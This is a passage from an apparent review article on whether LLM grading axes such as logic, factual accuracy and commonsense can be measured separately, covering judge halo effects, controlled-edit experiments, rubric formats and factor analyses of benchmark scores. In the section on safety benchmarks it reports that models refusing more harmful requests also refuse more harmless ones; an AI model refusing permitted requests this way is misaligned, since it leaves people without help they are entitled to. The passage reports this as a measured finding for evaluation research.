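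Local coherence scores are at least partly systematic, because most models scored higher on the same two datasets. About 68% of the variance in these scores lies between datasets, compared with 14% for correctness. Local coherence may therefore measure what kind of text a dataset elicits more than how well a model reasons.

The near-zero correlation with correctness (−0.083) is also unreliable. It becomes −0.51 when calculated from the seven models' overall scores. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval for −0.51 runs from about −0.91 to 0.39, so the true relation could be strongly negative, moderately positive or absent. Using four datasets gives 28 observations, but they still come from the same seven models.

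People could check a sample of the sentence pairs the classifier flagged. If most were real contradictions, the low correlations would be decent evidence of a separate dimension. For now, false alarms and insensitivity seem at least as likely to explain the low correlations.

### Comparing the four studies

| Study | Axes | Grader | Level | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathak and colleagues | Faithfulness, coherence, utility, factuality | GPT-4o-mini, shown the correct answer | Model and benchmark, probably averages | 9 models, 6 benchmarks | Three scores correlate at 0.90–0.98; factuality with them at 0.35–0.61 |
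| *Brittlebench* | Logical coherence, completeness, clarity, justification, overall quality | GPT-5, shown the correct answer but not the model's | Not stated; probably single traces | 1 model, 6 benchmarks | All correlations at least 0.9 |
| Feuer and colleagues | Correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness, style | Four judges | Probably models for correlations; single judgments for unexplained variance | 500 questions, about a dozen models for the correlations | Most correlations above 0.93; 26–90% of the overall verdict unexplained |
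| Şenol and colleagues | Correctness, consistency, robustness, local coherence, efficiency, stability | Separate formulas | Model and dataset | 7 models, 4 datasets | Four scores depend mostly on correctness; local coherence correlates with none |

The factuality score in Pathak and colleagues is the clearest sign of a second dimension, and the only score in the four studies that is devoted to factual support. It suggests that logic and factual accuracy are partly separate, at least in one judge's scores.

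None of the studies can show whether logical soundness and efficiency are separate, because none scores efficiency on its own. Pathak and colleagues combine it with correct calculation, and Şenol and colleagues combine it with correct answers. Feuer and colleagues' conciseness criterion measures brevity for the reader, and *Brittlebench* has nothing similar. None of the studies scores commonsense separately either.

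As in the invented example, logic dominates Pathak and colleagues' scores partly because three of the four concern it, and correctness dominates Şenol and colleagues' scores because four of the six depend on the final answer.

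## Does the overlap come from the answers or from the grader?

Suppose a judge scores 100 responses to the egg problem, and its scores for logic and facts correlate at 0.8. The correlation may come from the responses, because a model that loses track of a problem often makes both kinds of mistake, and then one score might be enough. Or the correlation may come from a halo effect, where the judge's overall impression of a response affects every score. In that case, the scores hide differences that a better grader could find.

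The psychologist Edward Thorndike described the halo effect in 1920. He had found that army officers' ratings of their men's physique, intelligence, leadership and character correlated more strongly than the qualities themselves plausibly could.

A grader can also link two axes for a good reason. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) asks whether a model's reasoning should affect a judge's view of its answer. A judge that can't work out the answer itself has some reason to trust an answer that follows from sound steps. This is a sensible inference rather than a halo effect, but the resulting overlap still comes from the grader. The paper also argues that a model that can't tell whether an answer is right probably can't assess the reasoning either, since both require knowledge of the subject.

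A judge's scores can agree with people's and still show a halo effect. Suppose people's logic and facts scores correlate at 0.6, and a judge ignores logic and copies people's facts scores into both columns. Its "logic" score will correlate at 0.6 with people's logic scores, which looks like reasonable agreement. In *Re-Examining Summarization Evaluation across Multiple Quality Criteria*, Ernst, Shapira and colleagues (2023) warned that some high correlations between automatic scores and human ratings are spurious when the ratings cover several qualities.

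### Human raters and long rubrics

When people grade with long rubrics, their scores often vary along far fewer dimensions than the rubric has criteria. *Transforming Rubrics Using Factor Analysis* (Baryla, Shelley and Trainor, 2012) analysed more than 1,400 rubrics on which university staff had marked students' talks. The rubric grouped 49 criteria under four headings, and staff scored each criterion 0, 1 or 2. The largest eigenvalue was 23.1, which accounts for 47% of the variance, and only seven eigenvalues exceeded 1.

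Twelve criteria loaded on the first factor, including "Builds an adequate argument", "Student identifies audience/groups" and "Develops theme". Baryla and colleagues think these criteria probably measure one skill, presenting a central message. But they also suggest that staff may have ticked whole sections based on a general impression of how the student was doing.

Their table of loadings fits both explanations. Each factor consists of one or two runs of consecutive criteria, such as numbers 29 to 43. People working quickly down a page would produce that pattern, but so would a designer who put similar criteria next to each other.

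Differences in how strictly staff marked could also add to the overlap. If some were generous and others harsh, all 49 criteria would correlate in the pooled data, even if every marker judged each criterion independently.

### An audit of twelve essay judges

It's easier to separate these causes when several graders score the same work. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve language models from four providers score 977 Portuguese essays, three times each. Students wrote the essays to practice for Brazil's national school-leaving exam. The rubric has five competencies, each worth up to 200 points. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data.

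Each judge's five scores were closely related, with an average correlation between 0.48 and 0.79 depending on the judge. Some of this must come from the essays, since good writers tend to do most things well. To remove that part, Sunkavalli used a statistical model that predicts each score from the essay's overall quality, the judge's strictness and the difficulty of the competency. Suppose the model predicts 120 points on all five competencies for an essay, and the judge gives 160 on all five, so every score is 40 points too high. If a judge's errors often go in the same direction within an essay, they correlate across competencies, and the average of those correlations is the judge's residual halo.

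Mean residual halo was 0.264. Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had the lowest, at 0.15, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the highest, at 0.49. So the judges did have impressions that affected several scores at once. The measure may exaggerate the problem, because the statistical model gives each essay only one level of quality. A judge that justifiably rates an essay higher than the other graders do on every competency will also seem to have a halo.

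Judges showed less halo than people when both scored the same essays on the same traits. Sunkavalli tested this by having eleven of the judges score two sets of English essays that trained raters had already scored. The human average was 0.148. The planned comparison had suggested that judges had more halo than people, and the gap of 0.116 was just above the margin of 0.10 that Sunkavalli had set in advance. But in that comparison, the judges and the people had scored different essays with different rubrics.

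| Comparison | Trained raters' residual halo | Judges' residual halo |
|---|---|---|
| Different essays and rubrics | 0.00–0.26 | 0.15–0.49 |
| Same essays and rubric, set 7 | 0.36 and 0.47 | 0.07–0.36, median 0.19 |
| Same essays and rubric, set 8 | 0.53 and 0.59 | 0.27–0.58, median 0.37 |

The human raters' residual halo rose even though their scores hadn't changed. In the first comparison, the statistical model estimated each English essay's quality from the two raters alone, so it counted part of each rater's general impression as quality. In the second, it also used the scores of eleven judges, who outnumbered the raters. If both raters liked an essay that most of the judges disliked, the raters' scores were now higher than predicted on every trait, which increased their residual halo. The first comparison was therefore probably biased against the judges, but the second may be biased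 against the raters.

Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved and acknowledges asking for the second comparison only after seeing the first result. The audit is good evidence that judges show a halo effect, but not that they show a stronger one than people do.

The halo in scores for reasoning could be larger or smaller than 0.264, because reasoning traces differ from essays. A judge may know that a trace's final answer is wrong, but an essay has no such answer. A single bad step can also ruin a proof, which is seldom true of a bad sentence in an essay.

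### Changing one quality at a time

Edits can give stronger evidence than correlations. If someone misspells a few words in a summary but doesn't change its facts, the score for factual consistency should stay the same. If it falls, the grader must have caused the drop, because the facts are identical in both versions. A correlation can't establish this, since spelling and factual mistakes may occur together. Researchers still need people to check the edits, and they need to include some harmless edits to see whether the grader reacts to every change.

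Hu, Gao and colleagues ran a large experiment of this kind in 2024 for *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*. They made 18 kinds of edit to 1,000 texts, mostly summaries and paraphrases, and had 40 annotators check, on a sample, which qualities each edit should affect. GPT-3.5 then scored the original and edited texts. The table shows how far its average scores fell, and an asterisk marks the quality each edit targeted.

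| Edit | Grammaticality | Coherence | No contradictions | No unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add spelling mistakes | 3.65* | 1.16 | 1.22 | 0.48 |
| Contradict the source | 2.78 | 2.91 | 3.68* | 3.41 |
| Add unsupported details | 0.41 | 0.22 | 1.18 | 2.17* |
| Swap two sentences | 0.17 | 0.15* | 0.14 | 0.16 |

One original summary said that Josh could get a Samsung tablet for less than an Apple one. The edited version said that Apple was the best brand and that he should avoid Samsung. Its grammar was correct, but edits of this kind lowered the grammaticality score about three quarters as much as they lowered the score for contradictions.

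Contradictions sharply lowered all of GPT-3.5's scores, but unsupported details did much less damage to unrelated scores, so GPT-3.5 was not simply giving every text one overall mark. It also missed some faults. Swapping sentences hardly changed the coherence score, although the annotators thought it should.

GPT-4 was better at noticing the targeted faults but worse at keeping the other scores unchanged. Both models are long out of date, so the size of these effects is weak evidence about current judges.

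Chen and colleagues tested seven newer judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5, on scientific claims. They exaggerated justified claims in two ways. Suppose a study supports the claim that a method may improve forecasts in one river basin. Changing "one river basin" to "all river basins" increases the claim's scope, and changing "may improve" to "substantially improves" increases its strength. Three people confirmed the direction of 246 such edits. The test also included 96 harmless edits to formatting, tone or clause order.

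A judge that often changes its verdict would catch many exaggerations for that reason alone. To compare the judges fairly, the researchers asked for graded scores and set each judge's cutoff so that its verdict changed on no more than 10% of the harmless edits. They call this "matched invariance".

At those cutoffs, the judges changed their verdicts on 38.3% of the scope edits and 26.2% of the strength edits, a difference of 12.1 percentage points. Resampling the claims gave an interval of 5.2 to 18.9 points. All seven judges changed their verdicts more often on scope edits, though for one the difference was only 0.3 points. The results also depended on the particular edit. Judges detected 37.9% of deleted conditions, a type of strength edit, but only 29.9% of widened populations, a type of scope edit.

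Each judge gave one overall verdict, so this experiment can't show whether an edit to one quality affects the score for another. But it suggests how a halo could arise. A judge that usually misses changes in strength would still have to score strength if the rubric included it, and might base that score on its general impression.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested seven language models and eight "typed decision models" as judges. Typed decision models return a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. The judges compared two responses to a mathematics or science question. Both had the right answer, but one was clearer and more coherent. In one test, which used 500 pairs, GPT-4-Turbo had corrupted the reasoning in the better response without changing its answer. A judge that takes reasoning into account should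 prefer the other response.

Their example of broken reasoning is that 3.8 is greater than 3.11 because it has fewer digits. This is useful for studying separate axes because 3.8 does have fewer digits and is the larger number, so only the inference is bad. A logic score should fall sharply, while a score for the truth of the premises or the final answer should stay the same.

Lukassen and colleagues measure bias as the share of verdicts that stay the same after the edit minus the share that change when they send the original prompt twice. If a judge kept 30% of its verdicts after the edit and changed 4% on repetition, its bias would be 26%.

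They also rewrote responses in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. When the better response had the emotional tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Some of that drop may be justified, because the better response was better only in clarity and coherence, and a fearful explanation of a sum may be less clear.

Judges in these tests also give one overall preference. The obvious next experiment is to have judges score the 500 broken responses separately on logic, efficiency, facts and the final answer. This would directly measure how much a logical error affects the other scores.

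### One criterion per call

A common remedy for halo is to ask about each criterion in a separate call, without showing the judge its other scores. Sunkavalli tried this with six cheap judges on 125 of the Portuguese essays. Median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved.

Part of that drop could come from noise. The judges' scores varied somewhat at random, and scoring each competency in a separate call makes this variation independent across competencies, which weakens correlations even if the judge is no better at telling the competencies apart. But to explain the whole drop, the extra noise would have to nearly double the variance of the prediction errors, which seems like a lot.

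Even when each criterion is scored in a separate call, the same overall judgment of the text can affect every score. GPT-3.5 gave lower grammar scores to texts with factual contradictions, even though each prompt named only one criterion. Hu and colleagues tried telling it to use only that criterion, having it list the relevant problems before scoring, and having it check its evaluation for unrelated considerations, but none of these generally had a large effect. The problem persisted when they left the criterion blank, which suggests that the model applied a default standard of quality that the instructions hardly changed.

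The choice between separate and joint calls seems to matter less for accuracy. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared judges with human labels on 5,003 text-criterion pairs from seven benchmarks. Three language models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, judged one criterion at a time in one run and the whole rubric at once in another. The accuracy figures changed somewhat, but the main conclusions did not. Similarly, in Feuer and colleagues' test, separate scoring changed models' ratings but largely kept their order.

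These results are compatible with Sunkavalli's. Suppose a response deserves 5 for logic and 1 for facts. A judge with a strong halo effect might give it 3 for both, and the total would still be right. Separate calls are therefore more useful for finding out what is wrong with a response than for ranking models.

### Binary checklists

Another remedy is to replace broad scales with yes-or-no questions. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of grading. Three of them are relevant here:

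- A single rubric: the judge reads all the instructions and gives one score.
- A list of items: the judge answers one yes-or-no question per call, and a program adds up the results.
- Decomposition: a language model splits the rubric into criteria and subcriteria, and a program chooses their weights.

Two other methods, which had models rewrite or optimise the prompts, did not beat the single rubric consistently either.

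The table shows each judge's average distance from the experts' scores, as a fraction of the scale, so lower is better. One benchmark has 48 answers to biology questions, with up to 22 items each, and the other has 70 attempts by AI agents to order DNA.

| Judge | Biology, single rubric | Biology, list of items | DNA, single rubric | DNA, list of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 | 0.060 | 0.081 |
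| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 | 0.105 | 0.131 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 | 0.041 | 0.086 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 | 0.045 | 0.076 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.038 | 0.086 |

Separate yes-or-no questions seemed to help the three smaller models with biology, perhaps because they had trouble handling many items at once. With separate questions, the two larger models did slightly worse on biology, and all five models did worse on the DNA tasks. The biology differences are uncertain because there were only 48 answers, and all five models are old.

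Decomposition gave larger errors than the single rubric in all ten comparisons, which used essays and tests of whether a model had complied with harmful requests. The program set the weights using artificial examples, and Dev and colleagues suspect that it fitted those examples too closely, so the results don't show that splitting a rubric is bad in itself.

RAND's main result is that the single rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points. But that figure compares the study's models with weaker models that also used a single rubric, so it isn't evidence that a single rubric works better than a checklist.

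These errors don't measure halo, because the researchers compared total scores. A checklist could make the separate scores more informative without improving the total, or the reverse. A long checklist also doesn't guarantee separate judgments, as the university staff with 49 criteria showed.

### Hiding the correct answer

A judge that knows the answer is wrong may mark down the reasoning for that alone. The judge in *Brittlebench* didn't see the model's final answer, yet its scores still correlated at 0.9 or more. This is only weak evidence that hiding the answer doesn't help. The questions were multiple choice, and the judge still saw the options and the correct answer, so it could often work out from the last few steps whether the model had got the question right. *Brittlebench* also didn't compare these traces with ones that kept their final answers, so hiding the answers might have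 lowered the correlations.

Hiding the correct answer as well would prevent that, but in *FLASK*, GPT-4 agreed much less with the students when it had no reference answer. A judge without the answer may also infer it from the quality of the reasoning, which links the two axes in the other direction.

As a compromise, a program can compare the final answer with the answer key while a judge without the key scores the logic of the steps. This prevents the key from influencing the logic score, but the judge may still solve the problem itself.

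Someone could measure the influence of the key by changing nothing else. Give a judge the good response to the egg problem twice, once with £9 as the correct answer and once with £7.50. The steps are identical, so any fall in the logic score must come from what the judge believes about the answer. (A careful judge might instead notice that the key is wrong, which would be a good result.)

### A different judge for each axis

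If one judge scores logic and another scores facts, an impression of the logic can't affect the score for facts, or vice versa. But as with the multitrait-multimethod matrix, this works only if the judges have different scoring habits.

Different judges may not make independent errors. On the graded scales in Rao and Callison-Burch, judges agreed with one another more than they agreed with the human labels. Rao and Callison-Burch also looked at the mistakes that two decision models had made with the most confidence. More than 85% of the language models' verdicts on those items repeated the mistake, compared with the roughly half expected if errors were independent. More expensive models from the same companies repeated them too. Some of these apparent mistakes may come from the labels, since human raters can follow conventions that aren't in the rubric. But if judges share a preference for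 a confident style, for example, a confidently written answer will get a higher logic score from one judge and a higher facts score from another.

Judges also differ in how strictly they score. On the Portuguese essays, which are marked out of 1,000, Llama 3.3 scored 30 points above the human reference and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 points below it. The 219-point gap averages about 44 points per competency, slightly more than one 40-point step on the scale. If Sonnet scored logic and Llama scored facts, almost every response would seem weaker in logic. A constant difference like this would not change the correlation between the two scores, but it would mislead anyone reading a single response's profile.

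Having each judge score a sample that people have already graded can correct much of the difference. With 100 such essays, subtracting each judge's average offset from the human grades reduced its typical error from 191 points to 160. The correction has to be repeated whenever a model changes, since switching from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 alone lowered the essay scores by 133 points.

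## Are logic, knowledge and commonsense separate abilities across models?

When a program marks answers against a key, the scores can't be linked by a halo effect, in which a grader's general impression of a model affects its scores on different tests. Benchmark results therefore offer another way to look for separate abilities. Researchers make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, correlate the columns and run a factor analysis, as psychologists do with people's scores on intelligence tests. If knowledge and reasoning are separate abilities, the models that score highest on knowledge tests shouldn't always score highest on reasoning tests.

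### Why a strong general factor is expected

Larger models trained on more text are better at nearly everything, and this alone can produce a strong first component. Suppose five benchmarks test five unrelated skills, and each score is the sum of a size part and a skill part. If the size part has a variance of 4 and the skill part a variance of 1, any two benchmarks correlate at 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. The first component then accounts for (1 + 4 × 0.8) ÷ 5 = 84% of the variance.

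If the researcher chooses models that differ less in size, so that the size part has a variance of only 1, the correlation falls to 0.5 and the first component's share falls to 60%. Among models of equal size, the correlation is 0 and each component's share is 20%. The skills are equally unrelated in all three cases, so the strength of a general factor depends partly on which models are in the table.

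### Early results: three factors or one?

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, and three factors accounted for 82% of the variance. The researchers named the factors comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next words of a text). Comprehension and reasoning correlated at 0.51, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.19 to 0.73.

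Knowledge and commonsense did not form separate factors. A test of factual knowledge and a test of commonsense both loaded at about 0.8 on comprehension, alongside tasks such as summarising news articles. School mathematics loaded at 0.96 on reasoning, and competition mathematics at 0.86. However, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, had the highest loading on reasoning, even though Burnell and colleagues had classified it as a test of knowledge.

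The reasoning factor also depends heavily on two models. On a scale where the average is 0, two successive versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 3.58 and 3.11, and no other model scored above 1.04. Those two models account for 78% of the variance in the published reasoning scores, so the factor may partly reflect whatever was unusual about InstructGPT. A second statistical method gave nearly the same factors, but it used the same 29 models.

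In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) analysed a much larger sample, with 591 models and 12 tests. They expected a general factor and four narrower ones: reasoning, subject knowledge, reading and mathematical knowledge. That structure failed because it gave two of the narrower factors negative residual variance, which is impossible. They then found a structure that fitted acceptably. It had a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variance and a weaker factor shared by the knowledge and reading tests. They chose this structure after seeing the data, so it needs confirmation on other models.

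In their table of correlations, commonsense correlated more strongly with knowledge than with mathematical reasoning, as in the smaller study. HellaSwag, in which models choose the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, correlated at 0.83 to 0.86 with three tests of subject knowledge but at only 0.58 with the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Winogrande, which requires commonsense to fill a gap in a sentence, showed the same pattern, at 0.90 to 0.91 with the knowledge tests and 0.69 with GSM8K.

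But a difference in difficulty between the benchmarks could produce this pattern too. Half of the models scored above 82% on HellaSwag, and half scored below 9% on GSM8K. HellaSwag therefore mostly distinguished weak models from average ones, while GSM8K mostly distinguished average models from strong ones. Their scores could correlate weakly even if both benchmarks measured the same ability.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because several correlated factors can all partly reflect one general factor. A general factor with loadings of 1.00 on comprehension, 0.51 on reasoning and 0.43 on language modelling would reproduce the correlations Burnell and colleagues found between those three factors. But a single factor can reproduce most sets of three positive correlations, so this shows only that the two studies' results are compatible.

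### Allowing for size, release date and shared ancestry

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the factors found by factor analyses of language models often just reflect model size. Kearns built a statistical model in which size affects abilities and abilities affect scores. After a penalty for complexity, it fitted a large set of public benchmark results better than ordinary factor analysis did, and the dominant factor disappeared. Size seems to explain most of what the tasks had in common in those data.

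Size explains less in Ilić and Gignac's sample, where the number of parameters correlated at 0.54 with the general factor. If size affects the tests only through that factor, holding size constant would lower the average correlation between tests from 0.73 to about 0.67. Many of the models had around 7 billion parameters, so their differences must have come from something else, such as training data. Parameter counts also don't reflect the amount of computation used in training.

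Another difficulty is that many models are closely related. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 entries from a public leaderboard and cut them to 591, partly by dropping models with similar names and the same size. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, point out that many leaderboard entries are adapted, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. Thousands of entries may therefore amount to far fewer independent cases.

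Hardy and colleagues compared six possible structures using answers from more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks. The table shows a standard measure of each structure's misfit (lower is better) and how well it predicted held-out answers (guessing gives 0.5).

| Structure | Misfit | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| One factor per benchmark, unrelated | 0.09 | 0.95 |
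| One factor per benchmark, correlated | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| General factor that acts through the benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| General factor plus unrelated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| General factor plus correlated benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

The last structure fits the data best but predicts new answers poorly, which suggests that it has fitted noise. The best compromise is a general factor plus a separate, unrelated factor for each benchmark. That is evidence of more than one dimension, but the extra factors belong to benchmarks and may reflect something like question format rather than abilities such as logic.

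Release dates have a similar effect to size. The research organisation Epoch AI notes that benchmarks covering many years correlate more strongly, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. In its data, the median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, which is only a modest difference.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) analyzed 19 models with scores on five benchmarks. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance. To remove the effect of time, Krakauer subtracted the score that each model's release date predicted, and the first component still accounted for 77%. Models that scored higher than their release dates predicted on one benchmark usually did so on the others as well.

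### Do reasoning models separate reasoning from knowledge?

Since late 2024, companies have trained some models to reason at length before they answer. This training could weaken the general factor if it improves mathematics much more than recall of facts. Krakauer reports a weaker general factor among newer models. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64% among those released from September 2024 onward.

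The second figure comes from only four models. With four models and four benchmarks, even random, unrelated scores would typically give the first component a share of around 60%. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor. When Krakauer added the models one at a time in order of release, the first component's share stayed above 90% on the same four benchmarks.

Krakauer also removed the first component and correlated what was left. The ten correlations averaged −0.24, and seven were negative, which Krakauer interprets as a sign of specialised abilities beneath the general one. However, removing the component would produce about the same average even without specialised abilities. The component weighted all five benchmarks almost equally, so removing it is almost the same as subtracting each model's average score. The five remainders then add up to about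 zero, and if they vary equally, their average correlation has to be about −1/4, or −0.25.

Competition mathematics and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, formed one group, which Krakauer calls reasoning. GSM8K and a programming test formed another, and MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, belonged to neither. The two groups might reflect a split between reasoning and more routine work, or simply a split by difficulty, since the first group contains the harder tests.

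A wider analysis also gives little support for a split between knowledge and reasoning. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one large component and a second that barely exceeded what random data would produce. Models that scored high on the second, named "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models, were good at agentic tasks but worse at vision and mathematics. Differences in companies' training priorities could produce such a component even without a deeper division between the abilities.

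The strongest sign of a difference comes from within MMLU. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, analysed the answers of 1,000 open models to its 14,042 questions and concluded that the total score reflects factual recall more than reasoning. The top 50 models by total score leave out about 22% (11) of the 50 best on the science and mathematics questions, enough to matter to someone buying a model for reasoning work. But the two lists share the other 39 models, whereas two unrelated rankings of 1,000 models would share only two or three of their top 50.

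Mathematics may also look like a separate ability because the questions measure these models badly. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, found that 46 of MMLU's 100 abstract algebra questions did not distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. The first component was also less dominant in abstract algebra than in high school psychology. If most models are guessing, their algebra scores will correlate weakly with all other scores, including other algebra scores.

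### Subjects in Humanity's Last Exam

Sharma and colleagues guarded their study of Humanity's Last Exam against several of these problems by simulating models with only one ability. They also tested real models, ranging from small open ones to Claude Opus 4.7, on questions in eight subjects.

If each subject needed its own ability, the same models should tend to get questions in the same subject right. Subject labels explained 3.5% of the variance in the main components of the answers. Simulations that assumed a single ability averaged 3.1%, and only 5% of them exceeded 4.2%, so the clustering by subject was within the range that chance would produce.

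Sharma and colleagues got a different result when they ranked the models in each subject and compared the rankings for every pair of subjects. The median correlation was 0.43, compared with an average of 0.68 in the single-ability simulations. Only 0.6% of those simulations gave a figure below 0.43. A correlation of 0.43 was typical of simulations with two or three abilities that correlated at 0.5 to 0.6. But the clustering test detected abilities that distinct in almost every simulation, and it found nothing in the real data. So neither a single ability nor the simulated sets of subject abilities fit both results.

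One possible explanation is that models have abilities that cut across subjects, which the clustering test could not detect. Recall and reasoning would be examples, since a chemistry question can require either or both. The study is therefore good evidence against treating subject scores as distinct abilities, but it provides little evidence on whether knowledge and logic are separate.

### When the criteria disagree

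A set of benchmarks does not always yield a strong general factor. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) estimated the abilities of 134 models on each of eight safety benchmarks. They used item response theory, which estimates a model's ability together with each question's difficulty and how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When they factor-analysed the ability estimates, one factor explained only 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three 77%.

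A general factor was weak here because models that scored higher on one benchmark often scored lower on another. Models that refused more harmful requests also refused more harmless ones, so scores on two tests of harmful requests correlated at −0.67 to −0.77 with scores on a test of unnecessary refusals.

The usual criteria did not agree on the number of factors:

| Criterion | Number of factors |
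|---|---|
| Comparative fit index, at the usual cutoff | 3 |
| Parallel analysis, using factor analysis | 3 |
| Parallel analysis, using principal components | 2 |
| Bayesian information criterion, from single questions | 2 |
| The misfit measure that Hardy and colleagues used | None fitted well |

Parallel analysis keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than random data would produce, and the Bayesian criterion penalises extra parameters. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues consider at least two dimensions well established and use three: refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness correlated with contextual harm at 0.65 but was almost unrelated to truthfulness (0.01).

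The three factors also correspond to how the benchmarks were scored. All four benchmarks in the refusal factor used language models as judges. Both in the contextual harm factor used a program that searches for set phrases. Of the two in the truthfulness factor, one used a classifier and the other used a measure of similarity to reference answers. Some of the separation could therefore be method variance, which Campbell and Fiske warned about. Method variance can't explain the negative correlations, because they occur between benchmarks that all used language models as judges.

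### From whole models to single responses

These studies provide less evidence about grading axes than their labels suggest, because most capability benchmarks count only right answers and so can't show whether a wrong answer came from a factual error or a faulty inference. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* sorts 24 benchmarks into those that mostly need knowledge and those that mostly need reasoning, and cautions that many need both. Scores on benchmarks with overlapping demands will correlate even if the underlying abilities are unrelated. Clark and colleagues scored facts and inferences separately, and found that GPT-3.5 improved on facts but got worse on inferences.

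Abilities that improve together across models can still fail separately within a response. Suppose a small model states a false fact in 20% of its responses and makes an invalid inference in 20%, independently of each other, while a large model does each in 2%. Factual accuracy and logic improve together from the small model to the large one. But 36% of the small model's responses contain at least one fault and only 4% contain both, so eight out of nine flawed responses have just one. For the large model, about 99 out of 100 flawed responses have just one.

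Real faults are probably not independent, but measuring how often they occur together requires scores for individual responses, which benchmark averages don't provide. Finding separate factors across models also wouldn't show that a judge can tell the faults apart in a single response.

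## When should correlated axes be kept, merged or reweighted?

People choosing between models usually want one number, so evaluators often average the scores on the axes. If several axes measure nearly the same quality, the average counts that quality several times. Shen, Qiu and colleagues, whose method for revising rubrics appears below, compare this to a doctor treating two blood tests for inflammation as independent evidence.

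### What overlap does to an average

Take the earlier invented example, in which three logic scores correlate at 0.95 with one another and at 0.50 with factuality. If every score has a variance of 1, the variance of their sum is the total of all 16 entries in the correlation table:

4 + 6 × 0.95 + 6 × 0.50 = 12.7.

The standard deviation is the square root of that, 3.56. Each score's covariance with the sum is the total of its row, which is 1 + 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.50 = 3.40 for a logic score and 1 + 3 × 0.50 = 2.50 for factuality. Dividing by 3.56 gives the correlations with the sum, 0.95 for each logic score and 0.70 for factuality. The average has the same correlations, because dividing every sum by four doesn't change them.

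If factuality gets half the weight and each logic score gets a sixth, the combined score correlates at 0.85 with each logic score and 0.87 with factuality. Merging the three logic scores into one and averaging that with factuality gives the same result.

An axis's influence on the average depends on the spread of its scores as well as its weight. If factual errors are rare and the factuality score has a standard deviation of only 0.3, its correlation with the equal-weight average falls from 0.70 to 0.58. Evaluators can rescale the scores to equal spread before averaging, but that also magnifies the noise in a score that barely varies.

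In the egg problem, response (a), which takes a dozen to be ten, might get 5, 5 and 5 for logic and 1 for facts, an average of 4. Response (c), which reaches £9 by matching threes, might get 1, 1 and 1 for logic and 5 for facts, an average of 2. The false fact lowers the average by one point and the non sequitur lowers it by three only because the rubric has three scores for logic and only one for facts. With half the weight on facts, both responses average 3. That is fairer, but the two responses can't be told apart by their averages, or from a response with 3 on every axis.

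An evaluator could flag any response that scores below 3 on some axis, which catches both (a) and (c). But every extra axis adds a chance of a false alarm. With five axes and an independent 3% chance of a wrongly low score on each, this rule will flag 14% of good responses.

### Reasons to merge and reasons to keep

Merging axes saves money if each one needs its own call to a judge. It also avoids false precision. Suppose two logic scores correlate at 0.95 and each has a very high reliability of 0.96. The difference between them has a reliability of only (0.96 − 0.95) ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 0.20, so a developer who tries to explain why a response got 4 on one and 3 on the other will mostly be explaining noise. Averaging the two scores cancels some of that noise.

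But a high correlation doesn't rule out rare, serious exceptions. Suppose 990 of 1,000 responses get identical scores for logic and facts, spread evenly from 1 to 5, and the other ten get 5 for logic and 1 for facts. The correlation is still 0.96. Those ten responses are well argued but false, and they may be the ones a hospital most needs to find.

Separate scores also give more useful feedback. A developer might fix (a) by giving the model a reference table, which would do nothing for (c). Correlations can also differ between models and tasks. The ones Pathak and colleagues found mostly in arithmetic, for example, may not hold for questions about medicine or law.

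It makes sense to merge two axes when their definitions are nearly the same and the differences between their scores don't repeat when someone grades the responses again. If the definitions differ and a failure on one axis would matter by itself, that axis is worth keeping even if its correlation with the other is 0.95. The evaluator can still reduce its weight in the total score.

### Splitting, filtering and weighting criteria

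Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, automate some of these decisions. Their method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD), writes a new set of yes-or-no criteria for every question:

1. A language model reads the question and eight sample responses, four each from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and proposes criteria.
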